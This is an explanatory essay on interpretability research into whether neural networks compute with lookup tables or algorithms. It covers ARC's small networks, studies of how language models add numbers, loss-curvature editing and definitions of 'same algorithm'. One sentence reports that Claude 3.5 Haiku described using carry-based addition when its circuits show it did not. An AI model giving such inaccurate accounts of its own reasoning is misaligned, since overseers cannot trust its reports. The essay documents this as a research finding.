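### Networks that nobody can yet explain

Some researchers hope to extend compact proofs to language models by using a crosscoder, a separate network that describes a model's internal values across several layers as a combination of a few features from a large collection. Gross explained to Filan that a proof could then go through the features instead of every text, as long as it also established a limit on how much pairs of features interact. Only the time to check the proof counts towards its length, so finding it is allowed to take a lot of computation. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) takes up this approach, but no one has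 yet built a complete formal proof.

Even much smaller networks are difficult to explain. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list.

ARC explains a network with ten parameters, which handles lists of two numbers and makes a mistake about once in 13,000 lists, in about 40 bits. The difference between the network's two scores is a linear function of the input in each of six regions, and ARC checked the regions one by one. The explanation uses 14 bits for the signs and sizes of the parameters, four for comparisons in four of the regions, and 22 for two near-exact matches in the other two. It is a small table with an entry for each region. ARC accepts it as a full understanding of this network, but wouldn't accept the same method for a much deeper one, where the number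 of regions grows exponentially and listing them would take more bits than the weights do.

The largest network that ARC believes it more or less understands has 32 parameters and handles lists of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. ARC used approximate symmetries to avoid checking every region separately.

ARC has also put substantial work into understanding a network with 432 parameters and 16 hidden units, which is right on 95.3% of lists of ten numbers, but has not fully succeeded. It worked out roughly what five of the hidden units do. One tracks the largest number so far, and others compare the latest number with the largest of a selection that leaves one out. Leaving numbers out is a sensible way to find the second-largest number, because that number is the smallest of the maxima you get by leaving out each number in turn. In the list 3, 9, 5, the maximum is 9 without the 3 or the 5,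 and 5 without the 9.

ARC used this idea to build by hand a network with 22 hidden units that was 99% accurate. But ARC couldn't match most of the trained network's units to units in the hand-built one. An elegant method can therefore solve the task and fit part of a trained network without fully explaining how that network works.

ARC challenged readers to estimate the 432-parameter network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as they could by testing it on random lists. One reader, Keane, sorted the hidden units into groups, one of which acts as a set of comparators. These all switch off if the largest number comes after the second-largest, but if it comes before, a different set of them switches off for each distance between the two numbers. Another reader found a formula that closely matched the values of four hidden units, using the largest and second-largest numbers so far. These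 accounts describe much of the network's behaviour, but neither reader had turned them into the estimate ARC wanted.

However, the network can't be a flat table. Ten different numbers can come in 3,628,800 orders, and a table that stores an arbitrary position for each order would take about 12 million bits. The network's 432 parameters, at 32 bits each, hold fewer than 14,000 bits. The network must therefore reuse its parts across many lists, though nobody has yet found a short explanation of how it does so.

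## Which do large language models use for small sums?

Large language models are trained to predict text and aren't designed to add. There are 10,000 ways to pair two numbers from 0 to 99, with answers from 0 to 198, so a table of the sums takes about 76,000 bits. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, the table would fit in about 21,000 parameters. The models in these studies have billions, so they have room for it. Their training data presumably also included many of the sums, so a right answer is weak evidence that a model calculated it rather than recalled it.

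Most of the evidence comes from models that researchers can download and inspect, mainly GPT-J (2021), Pythia-6.9B (2023) and the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and 3.1 (2024). Current models are far more capable, so the error rates below apply only to these older ones. The older models all process a number such as 36 as a single token, a unit of text treated as one symbol, and output the answer as a single token too. Their input therefore doesn't contain the separate digits that school addition uses.

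### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for the parts of Llama3-8B that do arithmetic with numbers from 0 to 300. Using activation patching, they found that six attention heads were enough to bring the information needed for addition to the equals sign. From layer 16 onwards, hidden units at that position, called neurons in these studies, produce the answer, and about 200 per layer (1.5%) were enough to do so. They repeated the main experiments on GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and the larger Llama3-70B.

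Each of these neurons is active for some pattern in the problem, and many directly raise the scores of matching answers. One is active when the sum is in the 250s and raises the scores of the answers 250 to 259. Another raises the scores of answers with a 6 in the tens place. A third is active when one of the numbers leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 5. The right answer gets a small boost from many neurons, and no single neuron determines it. Nikankin and colleagues call this collection of narrow rules a bag of heuristics, and conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorised sums.

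To test this, they wrote a program that compares the problems a neuron affects most with the problems a proposed rule covers, and counts a match if at least 60% overlap. It matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one rule. Disabling all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems it covers by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and lowered it less on other problems. The model still solved many of the covered problems because other rules also applied to them. More heuristic neurons applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, but they added slightly less to the right answer's score.

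A bag of heuristics meets the working definition of an algorithm because each rule applies to many inputs. A neuron for sums in the nineties applies to 955 of the 10,000 pairs, and a neuron for an even first number applies to 5,000. Neither would help much with a table of random answers, where pairs with sums in the nineties would have unrelated answers. Nikankin and colleagues reserve the word "algorithm" for a single method, like column addition, that works on any numbers.

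### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums, and found that nine values capture most of what the models use about a number a. One is a itself, and the others are

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

Each cosine and sine pair places the number a on a circle, where its position repeats every T numbers. A circle combined with a steady rise makes a helix, the shape of a spring. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of networks, gives the example of 17. It is at position 1 on the circle of period 2, position 2 on the circle of period 5, position 7 on the circle of period 10 and position 17 on the circle of period 100.

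To check that GPT-J uses these values, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's hidden values with the helix for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the right answer's score by 7.21. Copying in the right number's complete hidden values raised it by 8.34, and copying in only their nine main components raised it by 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order had no real effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result.

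Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the models add with a version of the clock, which adds angles around circles. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 move the helices for a and b to the equals sign. The hidden layers from 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and later layers turn it into scores for the possible answers. But they couldn't isolate the step that combines the angles, so their evidence is stronger for the circles, and for a + b as an intermediate result, than for the clock's trigonometry.

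A model could in principle add numbers as lengths along a line, without circles. GPT-J's hidden values contain a line that tracks the numbers very closely, but adding along it gives the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums below 100, while GPT-J gets more than 80% of them right. The circles with short periods help because they separate neighbouring numbers that are very close together on the line.

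GPT-J got 19.5% of the 10,000 sums wrong. When the wrong answer was a number, it was exactly 10 too low in 46% of cases and exactly 10 too high in 28%, so the model seems to get the last digit right more reliably than the rough size. Forgetting to carry would also make an answer 10 too low, but only when the last digits add up to 10 or more. Kantamneni and Tegmark found no sign that these errors were more common on such sums.

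### Rough size and last digit

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's models, uses separate paths for the rough size and the last digit of a sum. They trained a second network, similar to a crosscoder, to break the model's hidden values into features, then traced which features led to the answer for 36 + 59.

The approximate path has features for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which lead to a feature for sums near 92. The exact path has a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, and when they suppressed those for the final 9, it answered 91, so the tens digit was still right in both cases.

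This method doesn't need a carry. If the last digit is right, the estimate only has to be less than 5 away from the true sum. An estimate of 92 leads to 95, but an estimate of 89 would lead to 85, which is 10 too low. One would expect such a method to make errors of exactly 10, as GPT-J does. Kantamneni and Tegmark give a similar explanation, that GPT-J's final scores tend to repeat every ten numbers, so the answers 10 above and 10 below also score highly.

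The feature for 6 and 9 works like one entry in a table of last digits, which has 100 entries, or 55 if the order doesn't matter. This entry covers 200 of the 10,000 pairs. The Anthropic researchers also explain why a model might need such a table. Suppose a unit adds a value that depends on a to one that depends on b, and is active if the total is positive. If it is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 must add up to the same positive amount, so it is also active for at least one of those. A single layer of such units therefore can't pick out exactly the pairs that add up to 5, and the model needs an intermediate step.

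The same feature was active in text that doesn't mention addition. In one academic reference, the model had to predict the year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the first volume was 1959, so the year was 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in a table of astronomical observations, where the next number was the minute when a measurement ended, after starting at minute 6 and lasting about 39 minutes.

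When the researchers asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, its answer described adding the ones and carrying the 1, but it had not used that method.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 10,000 sums without a second network, and found individual neurons that track the last digit of the sum and others that track its tens digit. This makes it less likely that the second network, rather than the model, created the tidy features described above.

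### One adder for numbers and months

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examines how Llama-3.1-8B works out which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers to get 14, then converts 14 into February. It does this even though it represents the months on a circle, which it could have used as a clock with 12 positions.

They showed this by copying hidden values from questions about months into ordinary sums. In over 60% of cases, the model then gave the total, such as 14, or the total plus 100, which they hadn't expected. It never answered with a month. Two questions with the answer March but totals of 3 and 15 produced different numbers, so the copied values represented the total, not the month. Even when the model named the wrong month, it had often computed the right total.

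Most of the adding in layer 18 depends on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer. Disabling them cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while disabling all the layer's other neurons cut it only to 86%. With one exception, which Feucht and colleagues set aside, the neurons that mattered for months, weekdays and hours were all among these 28.

The neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group adds on its own circle. Each neuron pushes in a fixed direction by an amount that depends on the two numbers, and each group's pushes add up to an arrow that points to the answer on its circle. For 18 + 4 = 22, the arrows point to 0 on the circle of period 2 and to 2 on the circles of periods 5 and 10.

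Some of these neurons resemble entries in a small table. On questions about hours, one neuron multiplies two signals, one for a starting hour divisible by 5 and one for an added number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. It therefore responds mainly to one of the 25 possible pairs of remainders. The argument about 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 doesn't apply to this neuron, because it multiplies its signals. But period 10 alone has 100 pairs of remainders, so 28 neurons are too few for each pair to have its own, and they have to work together.

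Feucht and colleagues changed the model's answers by moving numbers around the circles, but they had to make the circles ten times their usual size. Goodfire calls the account incomplete for that reason. Feucht and colleagues also didn't study how the model turns 14 into February, a step that could itself be a small lookup table.

### Curvature, recitation and arithmetic

A network can store thousands of unrelated answers in the same weights, so shared weights don't prove a shared rule. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for a finer distinction in how a model's error responds to small changes in its weights. The curvature in a given direction measures how sharply the error rises as the weights move that way.

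Earlier research had linked memorised items to high curvature, because a small change to the weights can destroy an exact memory. Merullo and colleagues point out that averaging over many examples reverses this. Suppose one direction in the weights has a curvature of 1 for each of 1,000 examples, so its average is also 1. A direction used by only one memorised item might have a curvature of 100 for that item and 0 for the other 999, which averages only 0.1. Different memories use different directions, so each of these directions has low curvature on average, while a direction that many examples share keeps a moderate curvature.

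Calculating every curvature in a large model is impractical, so they used an approximation called K-FAC. They ran about 20 million tokens of text through the model and recorded, for each weight matrix, the values going in and the gradients coming back, which measure how the error would change with each output. They then found the main patterns in the inputs and in the gradients. Combining the i-th gradient pattern with the j-th input pattern gives one direction in the weights, and its approximate curvature is λᵢμⱼ, the product of the two patterns' strengths.

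They rewrote each matrix as a sum of such directions, kept those with the highest curvature until these made up 60% of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero. In OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, they did this to two matrices in each of the hidden layers 23, 24 and 25. The method can be applied without knowing which texts the model has memorised, though Merullo and colleagues used memorised texts to choose the layers.

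A test on image classifiers supports the idea. It used a classifier trained with random labels on 10% of its images, and the classifier could learn those labels only by memorising them. Removing the flat directions cut the share of random labels it reproduced from 81.6% to 3.5% and raised the share of those images it labelled correctly from 10.5% to 66.5%. Its accuracy on new images also rose, from 67.0% to 71.7%.

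OLMo-2 7B lost much more of some abilities than of others:

| Task | Share of the original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Word-for-word recitation | 3–16% |

After the edit, the model exactly completed 3.4% of a set of memorised training passages, down from 99.9%. For famous historical quotations, the figure fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity (lower is better) from 19.0 to 22.8.

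One word problem shows how narrow the damage to arithmetic could be. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model followed the same steps as before and correctly found 80 and 160, but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

The arithmetic losses could mean that the model has memorised the sums, much as it stores quotations, or that it calculates them with directions that few other tasks use. Merullo and colleagues leave both possibilities open. The second would reconcile their result with the shared adder in Llama. Curvature here is averaged over general text, most of which presumably involves no addition, so even an adder used for all 10,000 sums could have low curvature.

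The edit barely affected common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, but accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78%. The model has to store both kinds, because no rule gives either. Their different losses therefore also suggest that the method measures how widely a direction is used, not whether it belongs to a table or an algorithm. A better test for addition would average the curvature over sums alone. An adder shared by all the sums should then stand out, unlike 10,000 separate table entries.

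### Do the studies contradict each other?

Nikankin and colleagues deny that the models have a robust algorithm for addition, while Kantamneni and Tegmark name one. The choice of models can't explain much of this disagreement, because both studies include GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama.

The difference in methods explains more of the disagreement between the two studies. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted waves to the hidden values, while Nikankin and colleagues compared each neuron with a list of rules that they had drawn up by inspection. A neuron that follows a wave of period 10 in a + b and is active only near the wave's peak would match a rule such as "the sum ends in 4", so it could count as evidence in both studies. The 28 neurons in Llama are consistent with this, since each responds periodically and also helps to move an arrow around a circle. The bag of heuristics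 and the helix seem to be largely descriptions of the same mechanism.

Waves explain only part of how these models add. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for numbers that begin with 95, and a few waves describe those features poorly. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the helix for a + b explained less in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models. They suggest that Llama may use additional methods because its neurons multiply signals.

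The choice of problems matters too. GPT-J got 80.5% of Kantamneni and Tegmark's sums right but only 23% of Nikankin's, which used numbers up to 300 and came without instructions. GPT-J also seems to represent three-digit numbers differently from smaller ones, so a method that works below 100 may not work for larger numbers.

None of these studies examined a model that reads each digit separately, which would need some way of combining the digits. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) offers a closer comparison with school addition. It studied sums of several longer numbers, where the model writes the answer piece by piece. The hidden states formed groups around ten anchors, one for each digit. The paper analyses each position using the column's total and the incoming carry, much as a person would when adding by hand.

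### Small tables inside a shared procedure

Size can't distinguish a table from an algorithm here, even for the 28 neurons in Llama. Each neuron has three lists of 4,096 weights, so together they have about 344,000 parameters. At 3.6 bits per parameter, they could store the whole table of sums 16 times.

Shared intermediate results are much better evidence against a flat lookup table, which would have none. Llama produces the intermediate total 14 both for 6 + 8 and for six months after August, and later layers can use it in either setting. In Claude, the feature for 6 and 9 takes part in many sums, and replacing it changes the last digit of the answer as expected.

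The models also reuse subroutines, since the same neurons add numbers, months, weekdays and hours. But within a single sum, Claude finds the last digit and the rough size in different ways, instead of repeating one step for each column as school addition does with its digit-and-carry table.

The mechanisms only partly use the symmetry of addition. The helix for a + b has this symmetry because it depends only on the sum, but Claude's feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 also depends on which numbers are added. It should be active for 36 + 59 but not for 5 + 90, although both make 95.

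These results describe a mechanism that combines lookup with an algorithm. It uses small tables in which each entry serves many sums, and a shared procedure combines the values from the tables. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) warns that a single label for such a circuit suggests one self-contained mechanism, when researchers have found an "interacting plurality".

Nobody yet has a short explanation for everything these models do when they add small numbers. A table of last digits needs only about 330 bits, and a rule for estimating the size of the sum might add little to that, whereas the flat table needs 76,000. But when Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of the 4,587 most important neurons in GPT-J with fitted waves, they kept only about 75% of the performance they got with the real values. Nikankin and colleagues couldn't match 9% of the neurons they studied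 to any rule. Some of the unexplained part could be stored answers to particular sums.

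## Is there always a fact about which one a network contains?

Language models that add using small tables and a shared procedure are partly lookup table and partly algorithm. For some networks, there may be no fact about which one they contain, much as Quine doubted that anything could make one of two equivalent grammars the right one. One might doubt that there is such a fact because a program can turn into a table gradually, because many explanations can fit a single network, or because rewriting a program can hide what it used to be.

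### From a loop to a table

A programmer can turn the loop that finds the parity of eight bits into a flat table through a series of changes that each look trivial. The programmer first unrolls the loop into eight copies of its switching step, one for each bit. A two-entry table can then replace the first copy, a four-entry table can replace the first two, and so on until the table covers all eight bits.

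| Bits the table covers | Entries | Switching steps left | Inputs that use each entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7 | 128 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 64 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 16 |
| 6 | 64 | 2 | 4 |
| 7 | 128 | 1 | 2 |
| 8 | 256 | 0 | 1 |

As in McDermott's rewriting, no single change seems big enough to turn the algorithm into a table. Even the last change, which removes the only remaining step, starts from a program that is already very like a table, with 128 entries that each serve two inputs.

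This is a version of the paradox of the heap. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, yet removing enough grains does. The usual conclusion is that "heap" has no exact boundary, though people still use the word. The same is true of "algorithm" here, but the number of inputs that use each entry is exact at every stage, whether or not the word still applies. Different kinds of sharing also disappear at different points. Unrolling removes the shared subroutine immediately, while the running parity remains an intermediate result until the last change.

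### Is there a sharp definition of "same algorithm"?

Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no precise definition could capture what people mean by "the same algorithm". The logician Richard Shore had asked for a definition under which two programs in different languages could express the same algorithm, while other programs for the same function would express different algorithms. Such a definition would have to sort programs into separate groups, so if A is the same algorithm as B, and B is the same as C, then A must be the same as C.

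One of their examples breaks this rule with a table. A decision tree has 63 yes-or-no questions on six levels, and each answer determines which question comes next. A program that follows the tree asks six questions. Another program asks all 63 at once and looks up the result in a table with 2⁶³ rows. Intermediate programs ask the first k questions, use a table with 2ᵏ rows to find how far down the tree the answers lead, and continue from there one question at a time. Increasing k by one looks like a change in bookkeeping, but 62 such changes turn the program that follows the tree into the one that uses the giant table.

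In another example, Blass sorts exam papers by splitting them into small stacks, sorting each stack by inserting one paper at a time, and then merging the stacks. With one paper per stack this is mergesort, and with a single stack it is insertion sort. Textbooks treat these as different algorithms, but making the stacks slightly larger hardly seems to create a new algorithm.

People can disagree about whether two procedures are the same algorithm even without a chain of small changes between them. Most mathematicians use the name "Euclidean algorithm" for both the version that divides and the one that subtracts repeatedly, though a child who can't divide could only carry out the second. They also use it for a variant that replaces the remainder with the distance to the nearest multiple of the smaller number, although on some inputs this variant shares no intermediate state with the usual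 version.

The answer can also depend on what someone wants to do with the program. Suppose one program produces a long text and another reads it. A programmer could store the text, which takes memory, or recompute each character whenever the second program needs it, which takes time. Blass and colleagues think it is reasonable to call these different algorithms when time or memory is tight and the same algorithm otherwise. The parity series involves the same choice, since each change replaces some computation with stored results.

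These examples suggest that no single definition suits every purpose, but a sharp definition can still exist for one purpose. *Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023) defines an algorithm as a set of execution traces, which are records of how programs run. Under this definition, f(x) = x expresses the same algorithm as a differently written program that returns a true-or-false input unchanged. Including more or less detail in the records could change which programs count as expressing the same algorithm.

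Doubrovinski (2025), in *A metric on programs computing the same function*, replaces the yes-or-no question with a distance between programs. A chain of general rewriting rules, which never change what any program computes, turns one program into another. Each chain is scored by the length of the shortest description of its most complicated rule, and the distance is the lowest score among all chains connecting the two programs. For every function, some pairs of programs that compute it are arbitrarily far apart.

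However, this distance doesn't separate programs from their tables. It counts only the most complicated step, so many small steps never add up to a large distance. Unrolling a loop of fixed length and working out results in advance are simple general rules, so the parity program should be close to its own table. The distance seems to measure how hard it is to turn one program into the other by rules that are safe for every program, rather than how much internal structure they share. Doubrovinski also proves that no program can estimate the distance even roughly for functions with infinitely many inputs.

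### Many explanations of one small network

Several algorithms may fit the same network, even after an investigator has decided what counts as an algorithm. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for them to list the candidate explanations. Their main example has two hidden layers of three units each and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

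They first looked for parts of the network that compute XOR with everything else removed, and found 85 that do so perfectly. In each part, they then tried to interpret every unit as a logic gate by deciding which of its values count as 0 and which as 1. An interpretation was valid only if the gates followed from one another in the same way as the units' values. The parts had 45,543 valid interpretations in total, an average of about 536 each.

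They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two of the 56 formulas for XOR that can be built from AND, OR and NOT at the depth they considered. For each formula, they searched the network for units that could hold its intermediate values. A match counted as perfect if the network's answer changed as the formula predicted every time those values were swapped between runs. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each formula.

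A single unit can have several interpretations because its values aren't labelled true or false. Suppose a unit outputs a + b, where a and b are 0 or 1. Its values on the four inputs are 0, 1, 1 and 2. If only 0 counts as false, the unit is an OR gate, and if only 2 counts as true, it is an AND gate. The rest of the network may rule out one of these interpretations, but in these experiments many combinations of interpretations usually remained possible.

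The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the numbers, up to about four gates. A larger network, trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, had 3,209 working parts in its last few layers alone.

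Some of these explanations don't conflict. Two parts of a network can both compute XOR, just as Nanda's network for a time contained both memorised answers and a developing clock. In other cases the search may have created the ambiguity. The unit that outputs a + b can be accurately described as counting how many inputs are true. But Méloux and colleagues allowed only two-valued gates, so they would have had to call it either OR or AND.

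XOR also has only four inputs, too few for tables and algorithms to differ much. The formula "a and not b, or b and not a" has one "and" gate for each input whose answer is true, much like a table. The first gate in "a or b, but not both" is on for three inputs rather than one. On larger tasks, as with the card-shuffling networks, competing explanations may all imply that the network isn't a table.

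Méloux and colleagues also ask whether an explanation has to be unique. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network could use any explanation that lets them do so. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would help, since a very different one might need only one more unit.

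### Matching any algorithm to any network

Activation patching can test whether a network computes an algorithm's variable, but a variable rarely corresponds to a single hidden unit. Researchers therefore use a map that converts a layer's values into new coordinates and assigns some of them to the variable. They patch only those coordinates, then convert all the coordinates back into the layer's values. If the network's answers consistently match the algorithm's answers when its variable is patched in the same way, the algorithm counts as an abstraction of the network.

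Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be as complicated as one likes, any algorithm for a task passes this test on any network that meets five assumptions:

1. Someone could list the possible inputs, even if the list never ended.
2. Every layer has different values for different inputs.
3. In every layer, some setting of the values produces each possible answer.
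4. The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

The second assumption means a layer's values always identify the input, so the map can assign any value of the variable to any input. The third means the map can turn the result of a swap into layer values that produce whatever answer the algorithm predicts. In effect, the map can itself be a lookup table. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting, because such a map requires complete information about the network.

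Their experiments show that ordinary training can find maps like this. In one task, a network receives four short lists of numbers and has to say whether "the first two match" and "the last two match" are both true or both false. With linear maps, which only rotate or reflect the coordinates, the intermediate results were much harder to find in the third layer than in the first, but with complicated maps they could be found almost perfectly in every layer. The most complicated maps also reached over 80% accuracy on untrained networks with random weights.

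They repeated this with Pythia language models of 31 to 410 million parameters. Each test sentence mentions two people, one of whom gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm has one variable, for the order in which the names occur. With a complicated map, untrained models of every size matched the algorithm almost perfectly. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, so before then the map must have supplied the ability the model lacked.

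One reply is to allow only linear maps. In the largest model, the accuracy of linear maps stayed closer to the model's own performance, though it was sometimes higher. Another reply is to test the map on inputs it wasn't trained on. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the complicated maps failed.

Even a linear map can make a table look like an algorithm, however. In the hand-built table for addition modulo 5, a linear map can turn the values of the 25 hidden units into nine coordinates for the total a + b, which runs from 0 to 8, and 16 for everything else. Suppose an experimenter runs the network on 3 and 4, then swaps in the total from 1 and 3. The converted values cancel out in the score for 2 and add up to 1 in the score for 4, so the network answers 4. Every such swap works, so the flat table passes as a mechanism that first finds the total and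 then reduces it. This happens because the layer has as many units as inputs, so any property of the input is a linear function of the layer's values.

Making an algorithm look like a table is harder. In the small network with three ReLU units, the hidden values depend only on a + b, so 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 produce the same values. No map, however complicated, can recover from those values which pair the network received, so nothing after that layer can match a table with separate entries for the two pairs. The theorem doesn't apply because its second assumption is false here. Trained networks rarely discard information so completely, though, and a complicated map could use differences too small to affect the answer.

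### Demanding more of an explanation

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose stricter tests. An investigator divides the network and the explanation into the same number of steps, and supplies a translation from the network's values to the explanation's and another back. Four axioms must then hold for nearly all inputs, which the investigator can check on a random sample.

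| Axiom | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | After any number of steps from the start, the network's translated values equal the explanation's |
| Component equivalence | From the network's translated values, one step of the explanation leads to the network's next translated values |
| Prefix replaceability | If the explanation carries out the first steps and the network finishes, the answer stays the same |
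| Component replaceability | If the explanation carries out just one step, the answer stays the same |

The prefix axioms are included because errors can accumulate across steps. If each of 20 steps is wrong on a different 5% of inputs, every component passes a 5% limit, but the whole explanation could be wrong on every input. According to Palumbo and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues' evidence for their clock resembles the component tests but omits the prefix ones. Swapping tests usually compare only final answers, while the equivalence axioms also compare intermediate values.

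Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a transformer that decides whether a logical formula with ten clauses and up to five variables can be true. They interpret its first layers as identifying the clauses and its later layers as trying out combinations of true and false values for the variables. Five variables allow only 32 combinations, so the transformer can work through cases without storing an entry for each formula.

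But the hand-built table for addition modulo 5 also passes all four axioms. The first translation adds the two numbers in the active unit's pair. The second takes a total and activates any unit whose pair has that total. With these translations, "add, then reduce" fits the table without error. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that their axioms may not be sufficient, and here they are not, because the translation does the adding. In the network with three ReLU units, the translation only reads the value of the first unit.

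An investigator therefore has to count the map or translation as part of the explanation, much as every step of the check counts in a compact proof. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. For telling tables from algorithms, however, the size of the table is a natural limit, because a map that takes that many bits to specify could contain every answer. If someone shuffled the hidden units of the table for p = 113, a map from them to totals would have to specify a total for each of 12,769 units, which takes more bits than the 87,000 in the table of answers.

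### Hiding what a program used to be

Someone could also rewrite a program to hide how it works. An indistinguishability obfuscator takes a circuit and returns another with the same outputs. If two circuits are the same size and agree on every input, and the obfuscator rewrites one of them, no efficient method can identify which one it rewrote noticeably better than guessing, even with every gate of the result open to inspection. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) shows how to build such an obfuscator, assuming that four well-studied mathematical problems are as hard as they seem.

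An engineer could pad a circuit that adds modulo 113 by rule with idle gates until it was as large as a circuit for the table, then obfuscate both. Any efficient test of internal structure would have to give almost the same results on the two obfuscated circuits, because a test that distinguished the table from the algorithm would defeat the obfuscation.

This limits what an inspector can learn about a circuit's past, but the circuit's present mechanism may still be obvious. *Indistinguishability obfuscation with non trivial efficiency* (2016) points out that an obfuscator can avoid unproven assumptions by writing out the function's answer for every input. This takes time proportional to about 2ⁿ for n input bits, which is easy for the 14 bits of addition modulo 113. The resulting table depends only on the function, so even an inspector with unlimited time couldn't tell whether the original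 circuit used a rule or a table, though anyone can see that the new circuit is a table.

On large domains, a complete table is too big to obfuscate. A table for 64-bit inputs would have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ rows. The obfuscator could still hide which of two programs of manageable size it started from, such as a single method and a large collection of heuristics that always gives the same answers.

Practical obfuscation is also at an early stage. Jain and Jin, in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation via Mathematical Proofs of Equivalence*, explain that in all known general-purpose constructions, the security proof gets exponentially weaker as inputs get longer. The cryptography project PSE's roadmap for 2026 listed obfuscation for inputs of at least 64 bits as a future milestone and described it as the first practical kind "beyond lookup-table scale". The theorem also concerns circuits that someone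 has deliberately rewritten, and it gives no reason to think ordinary training hides mechanisms this way.

### Inputs between the listed ones

Two networks that agree on every listed input may still differ between those inputs. For p = 5, the network with three ReLU units and the hand-built table agree on all 25 pairs. Normally one slot for a and one slot for b hold a 1, but an experimenter could put 0.5 in the slot for a = 1, 0.5 in the slot for a = 3, and 1 in the slot for b = 1. The network with three ReLU units treats this mixture as a = 2 and answers 3. In the table, the units for (1, 1) and (3, 1) both have the value 0.5 and all the others are off, so the answers 2 and 4 tie and the answer 3 gets nothing.

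Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, used a similar test on a network trained on modular addition, whose representations of the numbers lay roughly on a circle. They fed in points from all over the circle's plane and recorded the answer at each one. The answers divided the plane into slices. The network's answer depends on which slice contains the average of the two numbers' points, much as in the pizza mechanism. The researchers could not have found the boundaries between slices from the listed inputs alone.

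They used the same technique on networks that predict properties of atomic nuclei from the numbers of protons and neutrons. These numbers are always whole, but the networks' predictions between whole numbers formed a mostly smooth slope. The predicted binding energy, which is the energy needed to pull a nucleus apart, rose mainly in one direction as the number of protons increased. This matches a standard formula whose largest term is proportional to the total number of protons and neutrons.

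Whether this criterion is internal depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Putting 0.5 in an input slot tests the network's answers over a larger domain and doesn't require looking inside it. Kitouni and colleagues instead changed values partway through the network, which is an intervention on the network but an ordinary input to the layers that follow. Activation patching is similar, since it gives later layers a combination of values that earlier layers might never produce.

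Enlarging the domain doesn't settle every question about structure either. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Neural Networks by Many-Valued Logic*, give the example of two networks that compute

max(0, 1 − max(0, 1 − x)) and max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1).

The two networks give the same output for every real number x: 0 when x is negative, x when it is between 0 and 1, and 1 when it is larger. The first has two hidden layers of one unit each, and the second has one hidden layer of two units. No flat table could list every real number, but a ReLU network always divides its inputs into finitely many regions and applies a linear formula in each. Someone could therefore replace either network with a table of regions, like the one ARC used to explain its ten-parameter network.

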